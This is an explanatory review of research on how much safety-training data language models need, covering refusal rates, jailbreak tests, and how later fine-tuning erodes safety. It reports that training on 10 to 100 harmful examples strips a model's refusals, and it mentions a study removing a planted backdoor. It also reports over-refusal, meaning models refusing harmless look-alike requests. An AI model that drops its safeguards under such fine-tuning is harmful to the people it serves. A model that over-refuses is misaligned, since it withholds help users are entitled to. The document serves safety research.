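# How much safety data a language model needs, and whether more of it makes safety last

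## Safety training, later erosion and how both are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Part of this training is meant to make the model decline harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner, while still helping everyone else. It uses safety examples, each of which pairs a harmful or sensitive request with the response the developer wants, often a refusal. Developers have used from a few hundred to several hundred thousand of these examples.

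A larger set of safety data may make a model safer when safety training ends. But models often go through more training afterwards, and even training on harmless material can weaken their refusals. Whether a larger safety set slows that weakening is a separate question from whether it improves the first test score.

### Where safety examples enter

Pretraining comes first and uses far more data than the stages after it. The network works through trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and an optimiser adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token a little better. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, reported using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text for midtraining,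 then another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the documents the models can handle.

The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B model. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained chat version to none.

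Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for part of that difference. The model now trains on requests paired with good responses, which it learns to reproduce. Safety examples usually enter here, mixed in with ordinary ones. For example, a request might read, "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away?", paired with the response, "I can't help you enter someone else's home. If she asked you to look in, she can arrange a key." A harmless request that looks similar would be, "I've locked myself out of my own house. Who can let me in?" The model should answer that one helpfully, and if it refuses, it has wrongly learned from the first example to refuse requests that only resemble harmful ones.

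Preference training follows and uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two responses they prefer, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. A safety example at this stage contains two responses, rather than the single response in an SFT example. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) describes models trained on 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 pairs built on harmless requests.

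Many recipes end with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and this stage may not involve safety at all. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) applied an open recipe to 75 small pretrained models but left out its final reinforcement-learning stages. That recipe adds safety examples from three public collections during SFT and none during reinforcement learning. Frontier developers now spread safety work across more of the training process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits that model's better alignment to changes from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

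After safety training, the developer may train the model again to add a skill. A customer may also fine-tune it on support tickets or medical notes, either through the developer's service or on downloaded weights. This later training data often contains no safety examples, and the people involved may not be thinking about safety.

### Safe at first, and safe afterwards

The two things to measure are initial safety, which is how safe the model is straight after safety training, and durability, which is how much of that safety remains after later training. A single test on release day measures only initial safety.

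An invented example shows how two models that do equally well on a safety test can differ after fine-tuning. Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers to 10 of 500 harmful requests (2%). A customer then fine-tunes both on the same 5,000 recipes, with the same settings. Model A now gives harmful answers to 30 of the 500 requests (6%) and model B to 210 (42%). A third model, C, goes from 8% to 9%. It was the least safe of the three before fine-tuning and its rate rose the least, but it still ends with a higher rate than A. The starting rate is needed as well as the increase, because a model that was already unsafe, answering 90% of harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning, would show no increase.

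Suppose also that A was trained on 50,000 safety examples and B on 1,000. A dose-response curve, which plots safety against the amount of safety data, would look flat between them on the first test but clearly sloped on the second. A large set might instead improve the first score and leave the later loss unchanged, so we need experiments to find out which happens.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a case like that of A and B. The experiment continued the pretraining of one model in two branches of 500 million tokens each, one on web text and the other on safety text, and then put both through identical SFT and DPO. The paper defines erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the refusal rate after DPO. The safety branch eroded less, although its refusal rates after SFT were not always higher. The erosion came from DPO, an ordinary stage of training, before any customer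 had changed either model.

### Scoring the answers

Two fractions carry most of the measurement. The first is the attack success rate:

ASR = harmful test requests that get a harmful answer ÷ all harmful test requests

Lower is safer. Some papers keep this name for tests that include a deliberate attack and call the plain figure a harmfulness rate, but the arithmetic is the same. The other fraction covers the opposite mistake:

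Over-refusal rate = harmless test requests that the model refuses ÷ all harmless test requests

The harmless requests in such a test usually resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the pair "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Reporting ASR alone can mislead, because a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports a less extreme case, comparing two training methods with matched scores on a harmful-request benchmark. On 1,000 harmless but alarming-looking prompts, the model refused 53% before this training, 66% after one method and nearly all after the other.

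Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the ASR either, because some responses that aren't refusals are harmless. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, and 25 were harmful. The other 19 were half-refusals, confused replies and safe redirections.

Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many to score by hand, so an automatic judge scores them. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. The second kind is a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The third is a general language model given written instructions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used this third kind in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies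 of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. For each request, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the tested model's answer and a scoring guide, and returned a score from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the maximum score of 5.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same answers. On 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a human annotator put the ASR at 5.0%, one classifier at 1.9% and another at 7.7%. The 7.7% figure was high largely because that classifier flagged refusals as successful attacks because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff for success also affects the ASR. Across two models' answers, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did, gave 1.3%. Using a panel of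 judges may not solve the problem, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that agreement among judges does not reliably mean they are right. Comparisons are therefore safest within one study that uses one judge. The choice of judge may explain a gap of two or three points, but not a jump from 2% to 80%.

### Unusual prompts, harmless training, harmful training

Most safety tests begin with direct harmful requests. Good models now refuse nearly all of the easy ones, so their scores are too close to rank them. OpenAI describes its earlier standard tests as "relatively saturated" and has replaced them with conversations drawn from cases its models were handling badly. Models can still differ on direct requests, however. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests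 somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Models with near-perfect scores on direct requests can have quite different weaknesses. All the models that Chang and colleagues trained tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, but they differed on prompts between these extremes. With the same safety training, two models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while two models pretrained separately on the same data agreed less (0.811). When the pretraining run differed, the jailbreak wording that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs.

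Harder tests of safety training commonly apply one of three kinds of pressure. Unusual prompts, including jailbreaks, don't change the weights and test how far refusal extends beyond the phrasings used in training. Benign fine-tuning changes the weights by training on harmless data, with no intent to weaken safety. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Only the fine-tuning tests measure durability as the term is used here, and a model can do well under one kind of pressure and badly under another.

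A 2023 experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues made fine-tuning a standard test of safety training. They trained two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for five passes over 10 harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 50.0%. A single pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, raised the rates less, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rates differ because the two tests used different system prompts.) Qi, Panda and colleagues later trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and found that its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates of the weights. They attributed this to shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

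These models are old, but the problem persists. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists safety erosion under harmless fine-tuning among the known failings of RLHF and DPO. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that some harmless examples erode safety far more than others, especially those that resemble harmful data in the model's internal representations.

The 2023 paper also noted that thousands or millions of data points had been used to make the models safe, while at most 100 were used to undo that safety. This is strong evidence that a large safety set does not protect a model by its size alone. It does not show whether safety lasts longer with a larger set than with a smaller one, because neither model came in versions that differed only in the amount of safety data.

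### What counts as more data

"How much safety data" sounds like a single number, and there are at least five.

The amount of safety data is usually given as a number of examples, which needs careful interpretation. The training set described in *WildGuard* (2024), one of the public collections that open recipes draw on, has 86,759 items. Of these, 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses, so fewer than half contain anything for a model to imitate. The number of distinct prompts can also be smaller than the number of examples. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained supplied three sampled answers to each harmful prompt, plus a refusal it was instructed to write, so one prompt could yield up to four examples. Four refusals of one request probably teach a model less than refusals of four different requests, but both count as four examples.

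The amount of safety data can be measured in tokens, which count the volume of text. A thousand refusals of 20 tokens each come to 20,000 tokens, while a thousand explained refusals of 300 tokens each come to 300,000. It can also be measured as a share of the training mix. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares SFT sets of 10,000 records in which safety prompts make up half, all or none. The 5,000 safety records in the half-safety set would be 0.5% of a set of one million. Training may also pass over the same data more than once, and each pass, called an epoch, repeats every example without adding new ones.

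Passes lead to the commonest confusion in this subject. A model trains in steps, each of which updates the weights on one batch of examples:

steps = examples × passes ÷ batch size

With batches of 100, one pass over 1,000 safety examples takes 10 steps and one pass over 10,000 takes 100. If the model trained on 10,000 examples is safer, the cause may be the greater variety of examples or the tenfold increase in weight updates. Giving the small set ten passes equalises the steps, but the model then sees each example ten times and may memorise it. A careful experiment includes both comparisons, but many experiments do not. Zbib and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully equalise training budgets across their mixtures.

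How much fine-tuning erodes safety also depends on the training settings, not only the data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the same harmless Alpaca data throughout and found that higher learning rates (larger changes per step) and smaller batches generally eroded safety more, while extra passes over the data did not necessarily erode it further. Comparisons of erosion therefore need to use the same settings as well as the same data.

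Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes fixing a safety target and finding the least safety data that meets it, with limits on over-refusal and lost capability so that a model cannot qualify by refusing everything. Whether this requirement rises or falls with model size can depend on the unit used to measure it. Canale reanalysed public data on small text classifiers trained to resist attacks, and asked what it took to bring the attack success rate (ASR) down to 10% as the classifiers grew. The number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, but the computation needed rose as N^0.60 because larger classifiers used more computation per example. A classifier ten times larger thus needed about 60% fewer examples but about four times the computation.

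## How safe behaviour grows with the number of examples

Every point on a dose-response curve costs a training run, so researchers have mostly worked with small models and a handful of doses.

### The first curves

Meta ran an early experiment on the effect of adding more safety data in 2023, while building Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its Llama 2 models. It trained six variants on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0, 1 (about 1,000 samples), 10, 25, 50 or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety samples. Two reward models, which Meta had trained on its own annotators' preferences, then scored the variants' answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

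As the amount of safety data increased, the mean safety score rose and very unsafe answers gradually became rarer. The drop in very unsafe answers is the more useful result, because those answers do the damage, while the mean can rise just because acceptable refusals are better written. Mean helpfulness stayed level, which Meta thought was probably because the data mix already contained so many helpfulness examples.

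False refusals increased. With all the safety data, the model still wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts Meta had put together, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack (a sweet). On these prompts, the rate rose as safety data was added.

Written demonstrations stopped being useful much sooner than preference data did. Meta stopped collecting them after a few thousand and moved its safety work to RLHF because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

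Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested much smaller amounts of safety data. They took 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. To make these examples, they drew 2,000 hostile questions from a collection Anthropic published, then used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe reply, usually a refusal. They trained three base models with 7 to 13 billion weights and found much the same pattern in each.

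Harm scores began to fall at 100 safety examples, which was half a percent of the mix, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. With no safety examples, the 7-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions researchers checked by hand. Ordinary ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

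With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Someone who chose the number of examples from the harm scores alone would see no reason to stop at 500, and could end up with an assistant that responds this way to a question about killing weeds.

The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the training with the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") in place of the instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A half-and-half mix did about as well as instructions alone. The curve plots only the number of examples, so it doesn't show the effect of wording.

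### Ten examples for a reasoning model

Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have moved towards much smaller safety sets. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from about 40,000 examples in SafeChain to about 1,000 in STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal, all public sets from 2025. These sets also differ in how they were built. STAR-1, for example, was heavily filtered and has the model reason from written policies. This change in practice therefore doesn't show what would happen to SafeChain's effect if most of its examples were deleted.

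Researchers had good reason to want fewer examples, because safety training tends to damage a reasoning model's ability to reason, a loss they call the safety tax. When Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model, s1.1-7B, on 100, 300 and then 600 examples from DirectRefusal, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They blame the style of the safety answers, which other models or people wrote, and say that training on them pulls the model away from its own way of working. Having the model first rewrite the examples in its own words recovered much of the loss.

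They then tried ten examples from each set.

| Safety set | Examples | Safe answers, mean of three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails test | Harmless look-alike prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
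| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

Ten examples did most of the work on the three main tests. A hundred times as many added ten points at best, and on BeaverTails, which uses a different automatic judge, the ten-example models actually did better for two of the three sets. Xie and colleagues conclude that a few examples activate refusal in a model that already has the relevant knowledge, and that more copies of the same pattern add little. (The superficial alignment hypothesis makes a broader claim of this kind.)

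Ten examples look much less sufficient in the last column, where every ten-example model refused about half or more of the harmless look-alikes. The ten examples drawn from R1-ACT all happened to be harmful requests, while the full set also contains cases where the model reasons that a request is fine. The model answered 81.2% of the look-alikes after training on the full set, compared with 43.8% after training on the ten. The other 949 examples seem to have taught the model more about when to refuse than about how to refuse.

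The starting model matters too. s1.1-7B was made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning. The original assistant gave safe answers 82.8% of the time on the same three tests, and the training cut that rate by more than half. Ten examples may have been enough because they restored behaviour the model once had. A base model that has never refused anything might need more.

### From 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

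Guan, Chen and Pan (September 2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, covered a much wider range of dataset sizes, from 100 to 63,094 preference pairs. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of answers with human safety labels. They tested the model on harmful requests placed inside a jailbreak wording that discourages refusal. Before the DPO training, it gave harmful answers to 34.9% of these requests.

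They ran the series twice, once with pairs from the whole collection and once with a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt.

| Preference pairs | ASR, whole collection | ASR, filtered subset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | 25.0% | |
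| 5,406 | | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

Training on a few hundred pairs from the collection had no measurable effect. From 1,000 pairs upwards, each doubling reduced unsafe behaviour by about 3.6 percentage points on average, and it was still falling when all the pairs had been used. For reasoning models, by contrast, ten examples were nearly enough.

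Training on 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as training on 40,000 from the whole collection. The model presumably learns little about whether to refuse from a pair whose answers are both safe or both unsafe. Filtering also helped on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where training on the 5,406 filtered pairs reduced the ASR on this test to zero, while training on all 63,094 pairs left it at 12.5%.

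The small model's near-zero ASR is partly due to reluctance to answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused 47.6% of harmless prompts on a standard over-refusal test before training, and 69.2% after training on the 5,406 filtered pairs. But the Llama model's over-refusal fell from 10.8% to 8.8%, so this much safety data doesn't always make a model more reluctant.

Accepting lower-quality examples to get more data can leave a model no better. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, trained a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model over four rounds. In each round, a second model wrote new hostile prompts, the target model answered them, and the answers that two reward models scored highly enough became the next safety examples. Lowering the required scores added more examples, but safety and helpfulness changed little and did not improve steadily as the number of examples grew. The best safety threshold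 was 0.8, which was fairly strict among the values tried, from 0.4 to 0.9.

### Whether a scaling law exists

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a result from the size of a model or the amount of data. Researchers have reliable scaling laws for how well a model predicts text. A scaling law for safety data could predict a particular model's attack success rate (ASR) from the amount of safety data, or how much safety data models need to reach a fixed target as they grow.

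Guan and colleagues did not fit a formula to their curves, and their results don't follow the usual one, a power law, in which every doubling of the data would cut the ASR by the same fraction. On the whole collection, each doubling cut it by about 13% between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and by about 23% from there to 63,094. On the filtered data, the cut per doubling grew much more. The results are also weak evidence for any general law, because they come from one small model with a single run at every dose above 200.

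The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from Canale, who in October 2026 added a pilot experiment to the reanalysis of text classifiers. Canale preregistered the pilot, publishing the targets and the rule for reading the results before collecting them, so that nobody could pick a flattering definition afterwards. The pilot used Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In each run, Canale trained a small add-on to the released model and counted the examples it took to meet a fixed target and still meet it at the next checkpoint. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had to stay within two points of their starting value.

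The pilot measured false answers to trick questions, choices that express a wish for things like power or survival, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever view the user has stated. Canale had tried a jailbreak category during development but dropped it before registration, so the pilot did not measure refusal of harmful requests. It is evidence about what it takes to correct a model's behaviour in general, and only indirect evidence about safety training as the term is used here.

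Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the targets of at most 10% false answers and at most 5% risky choices. The number needed fell roughly as N^−1.05 for false answers and N^−0.52 for risky choices, where N is model size. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 91% fewer examples for false answers and 70% fewer for risky choices. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. In a repeat on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, larger models again needed fewer examples for both false answers and risky choices, although the result for risky choices depended heavily on the smallest model.

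Part of the larger models' advantage was that they made fewer errors to begin with. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers to 53% of the questions and the largest to 12%, which is already close to the target. Canale therefore also checked how many examples each model took to halve its own error rate. That number fell only as about N^−0.43, with an interval that reached zero. So bigger models may just have less to correct, and may not learn the correction much faster.

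The pilot also tested models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Training on 128 to 256 safety examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour at all five model sizes tested. Without the trigger in the examples, even 4,096 of them failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

There is also a mathematical reason to be careful about extrapolating from small models. Suppose the examples a model needs are a sum over several kinds of failure, each with its own power law:

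D(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

Canale proves that the slope of such a sum on a plot with logarithmic axes rises as N grows, moving from the smallest exponent towards the largest. In an invented case with N in billions of weights, one kind of failure needs 900 × N^−0.5 examples and another needs 100 × N^0.5. A model with 1 billion weights then needs 1,000 examples in total, and one with 4 billion needs 650. A power law drawn through those two points predicts about 275 at 64 billion, but the correct total is about 910, because the second kind of failure, which was minor in the small models, now accounts for most of the examples. The slopes in the pilot did rise with model size. But training against false answers also reduced risky choices, by 16 percentage points on average, so the numbers of examples needed for each kind of failure can't simply be added together.

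Detectors of harm do have scaling laws. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful content. They trained probes on 20 base models, using from 32 to a million labelled examples. The examples came in closely matched pairs, such as a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes and the same request about stage money. They measured error as the chance that a probe rates a random harmless example as more harmful than a random harmful one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

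With a million labels, the error fell as a power law in model size. For Qwen2.5 models judging whether statements are true, it was

E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

with N in billions, which means about 14% less error for each doubling in size. The number of labels D enters in another way:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 ÷ (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7 billion weights, E(N) is about 0.10, and only a larger model, not more labels, can reduce the error below that. The formula gives an error of 0.30 at about 1,300 labels, 0.13 at 13,000 and 0.10 at 130,000. Formulas of the same form, with different constants, fitted all five model families. When fitted to a family's smaller models, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

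There are two reasons to doubt that refusal improves with more examples the way a probe does. First, training a probe leaves the language model unchanged and only tests whether information about harm can be read from it. Refusing requires the model to act on that information, and a base model can have a clear internal sign that a request is harmful and still answer it. Second, ASR fell further in the filtered runs of Guan and colleagues than the probe formula predicts. If the formula's curve starts at 34.9% and passes through their result of 24.0% at 1,000 pairs, then even with a floor of zero it predicts an ASR of about 10% at 5,406 pairs, where they measured 0.3%.

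Another kind of curve plots harmful answers against the pressure on the model instead of the amount of safety data. Anthropic reported in 2024 that, for very long prompts, safety training changed where this curve started but not its slope.

### What the curves share, and what may distort them

More safety data usually lowered the harm score, but the point at which extra examples stopped helping depended heavily on the test. On plain harmful requests, a few hundred examples or fewer brought most of the gain. For the rare worst answers in Meta's experiment and the jailbreak prompts used by Guan and colleagues, adding data kept helping into the tens of thousands of examples. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a quarter to a half of its attack samples were enough for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through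 only a few of many sub-networks. But the training used the same families of jailbreak as the test, which makes the task easier.

A test made up of direct requests can hide the effect of adding more safety data. Before any extra training, the small Qwen model in the 63,094-pair experiment gave harmful answers to just 6.1% of direct requests, and training on 5,406 filtered pairs reduced that to zero. The test could therefore show at most 6.1 percentage points of improvement, whatever the amount of data.

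A more awkward problem is that larger doses also bring more training steps. Guan and colleagues used batches of 256 pairs and two passes through the data at every dose, so 100 pairs gave the model at most two updates, 1,000 pairs about eight, and 63,094 pairs nearly 500. Their curve may start flat only because two updates can't change a model much. They acknowledge that the experiment measures scaling under a fixed recipe and does not isolate the quantity of data. Canale's pilot has the same problem. Each batch held 32 examples and none repeated, so a model that needed 128 examples also needed four updates.

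Differences in training length are less of a problem in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Every training set included 20,000 general instructions, so going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples raised the total number of updates only from about 630 to 690. But the model still trained on safety examples twenty times as often, and none of these experiments used extra passes over a small set to separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

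The models are also small by current standards, and their starting points differ. Meta and Bianchi et al. started from base models, while Guan et al. and Xie et al. started from models that had already been through assistant training. When a model already refuses some requests, the curve shows only how much the new data adds. Applying any of these amounts of data to a frontier model would mean extrapolating across both size and starting point, without a scaling law to guide the estimate.

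Some curves may look too steep because the judges were closely tied to the training data. In *MART*, the reward model that scored the final answers had also chosen the training examples. By its scores, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% over the four rounds, an improvement of 84.7%. Human raters found a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, an improvement of about 54%. The reward model therefore overestimated the unsafe rate before training and underestimated it afterwards. Meta's 2023 curve relied on Meta's own reward models in much the same way. The judge that Bianchi and colleagues trained had seen some of the questions behind their safety examples. They argued that this should not matter because the test prompts came from elsewhere, and OpenAI's moderation tool, their second judge, showed the same downward trend. Guan and colleagues used a separate language model as judge, and it agreed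 with 98.6% of the 624 labels that one of them had assigned by hand. A lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the fall they reported from 34.6% to 9.9%.

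## Over-refusal and what the safety examples contain

Adding safety examples increases over-refusal by an amount that depends heavily on what the training data contains. When researchers kept the number of safety examples fixed but changed the responses, the requests or the ordinary data used alongside them, over-refusal changed by tens of percentage points. They tested the models right after safety training, so the results apply to initial safety, not to how long it lasts.

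### How a refusal becomes attached to a word

Suppose a safety set contains 50 requests with the word "shoot", all about shooting people, and every response begins "I'm sorry, but I can't". A model can fit those examples by learning what makes a request violent, but it can fit them equally well by learning the simpler rule of apologising whenever "shoot" appears. A model that learns the simpler rule will apologise to a photographer who asks where to shoot a portrait. Another 500 examples of the same kind would only strengthen the rule. Correcting it requires training on harmless requests that contain the word.

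Kim and Kim tested this with 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They paired most requests with a response that explains what is wrong with the request but never declines it. Only the responses to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 in total, also opened with a refusal. They made a version of this dataset for each of five words and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version. Then they asked 50 harmless questions per word.

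Without any refusals in its training data, the model properly answered 88% of the harmless "shoot" questions. When trained with refusals to "shoot" requests, it answered 72%, while the four models trained with refusals targeting other words still answered at least 88%. The drop was smaller for "kill", from 82% to 76%. For "money", the drop was less specific to the targeted word, because all five models trained with refusals answered fewer of those questions.

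A fixed opening increased over-refusal even when it wasn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the model answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test. The share it answered fell from 71% to 44%, compared with 39% when the opening was a refusal. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from using a stock phrase only on harmful requests, whatever the phrase means. Wording the refusal in 15 different ways helped, but raised the share only to 55%.

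### Refusals, reasons or both

Kim and Kim also compared three kinds of response at four sizes of safety set: a bare refusal, a reason with no refusal, and a refusal followed by a reason. The figures below show how many of the harmless XSTest questions Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
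| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

None of these twelve models complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests on either of two tests. After training on 256 bare refusals, the model complied with only 2% or 3% of them. Training on 2,048 reduced that to 1% or less, but the model also answered two-thirds fewer harmless questions. When the examples contained only reasons, going from 256 to 2,048 made almost no difference to how many harmless questions the model answered.

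Other models did less well when trained on reasons alone. Qwen2.5-7B answered 65% of the harmless questions after 256 examples and 54% after 2,048. Leaving out the refusal also reduced safety somewhat. After training on 512 reasons, Mistral-7B complied with 12% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 3% when the responses also contained a refusal.

Reasons are longer than refusals, so length could have explained the gap. Kim and Kim checked this by cutting each reason to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal, and Llama still answered 74% of the harmless questions. The content of the reasons mattered more. Llama answered 80% when the reasons named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), compared with 66% when they referred more vaguely to "this kind of behavior".

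### How much ordinary data surrounds the refusals

A training set can also contain nothing but refusals. When Zbib and colleagues trained five Arabic-capable models this way, three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two passed 80% by step 30. Refusing was the right response to every request in training, so nothing discouraged the models from refusing harmless ones too.

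A developer can cause over-refusal by adding safety data and nothing else. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that this happened when they were building a Portuguese-language assistant with 1.7 billion weights at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Their earlier training mix used 50 harmful requests and was about 49% general instructions. They increased the harmful requests to 465 and generated several refusals for each, which gave 1,539 refusal examples. They left the general data at 200 examples, so its share fell to 10.6%. The new model refused all 16 harmful test requests, but it also refused 17 of 34 harmless ones, nearly twice the earlier rate.

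Using 1,700 general examples brought their share back to about 49% and cut the wrong refusals from 17 to 8. Some of the remaining wrong refusals were responses to people trying to help a friend in crisis. The team therefore raised the number of helpful answers to harmless requests from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises. This cut the wrong refusals to 4 without removing any refusals from the training data. The final model still refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests on this test.

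Menezes and colleagues then varied general data from 10% to 60% of the mix, in steps of 10 points, while keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers. Wrong refusals fell from 11 of 34 at 10% to 3 at 40% and 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them beyond that. The team recommends 40%. They did only one training run per mix, so the two-prompt rise at 60% could easily be noise, but the fall from 11 to 2 is much harder to attribute to chance.

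The number of refusal examples stayed the same throughout the scan, so it alone can't explain the differences in over-refusal. The scan doesn't fully separate the effect of the share of general data from the effect of its amount. Raising the share meant adding general examples, from about 200 at the low end to about 2,700 at the high end, which also more than doubled the length of training. A cleaner test would change the size of the whole mix while keeping its proportions.

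The team later tested the chosen model on its own larger test sets. The model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The team then read the six answers to harmful requests that its automatic check had not counted as refusals, and found one real safety failure.

They had first tried DPO three times, across two generations of the model, and it failed each time. In one attempt the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 harmful requests when it wrote its own answers. A refusal that starts out very unlikely can become much more likely, and outrank one particular harmful answer, while still being unlikely overall. The DPO runs by Guan and colleagues, which did work, began with models that already refused some requests.

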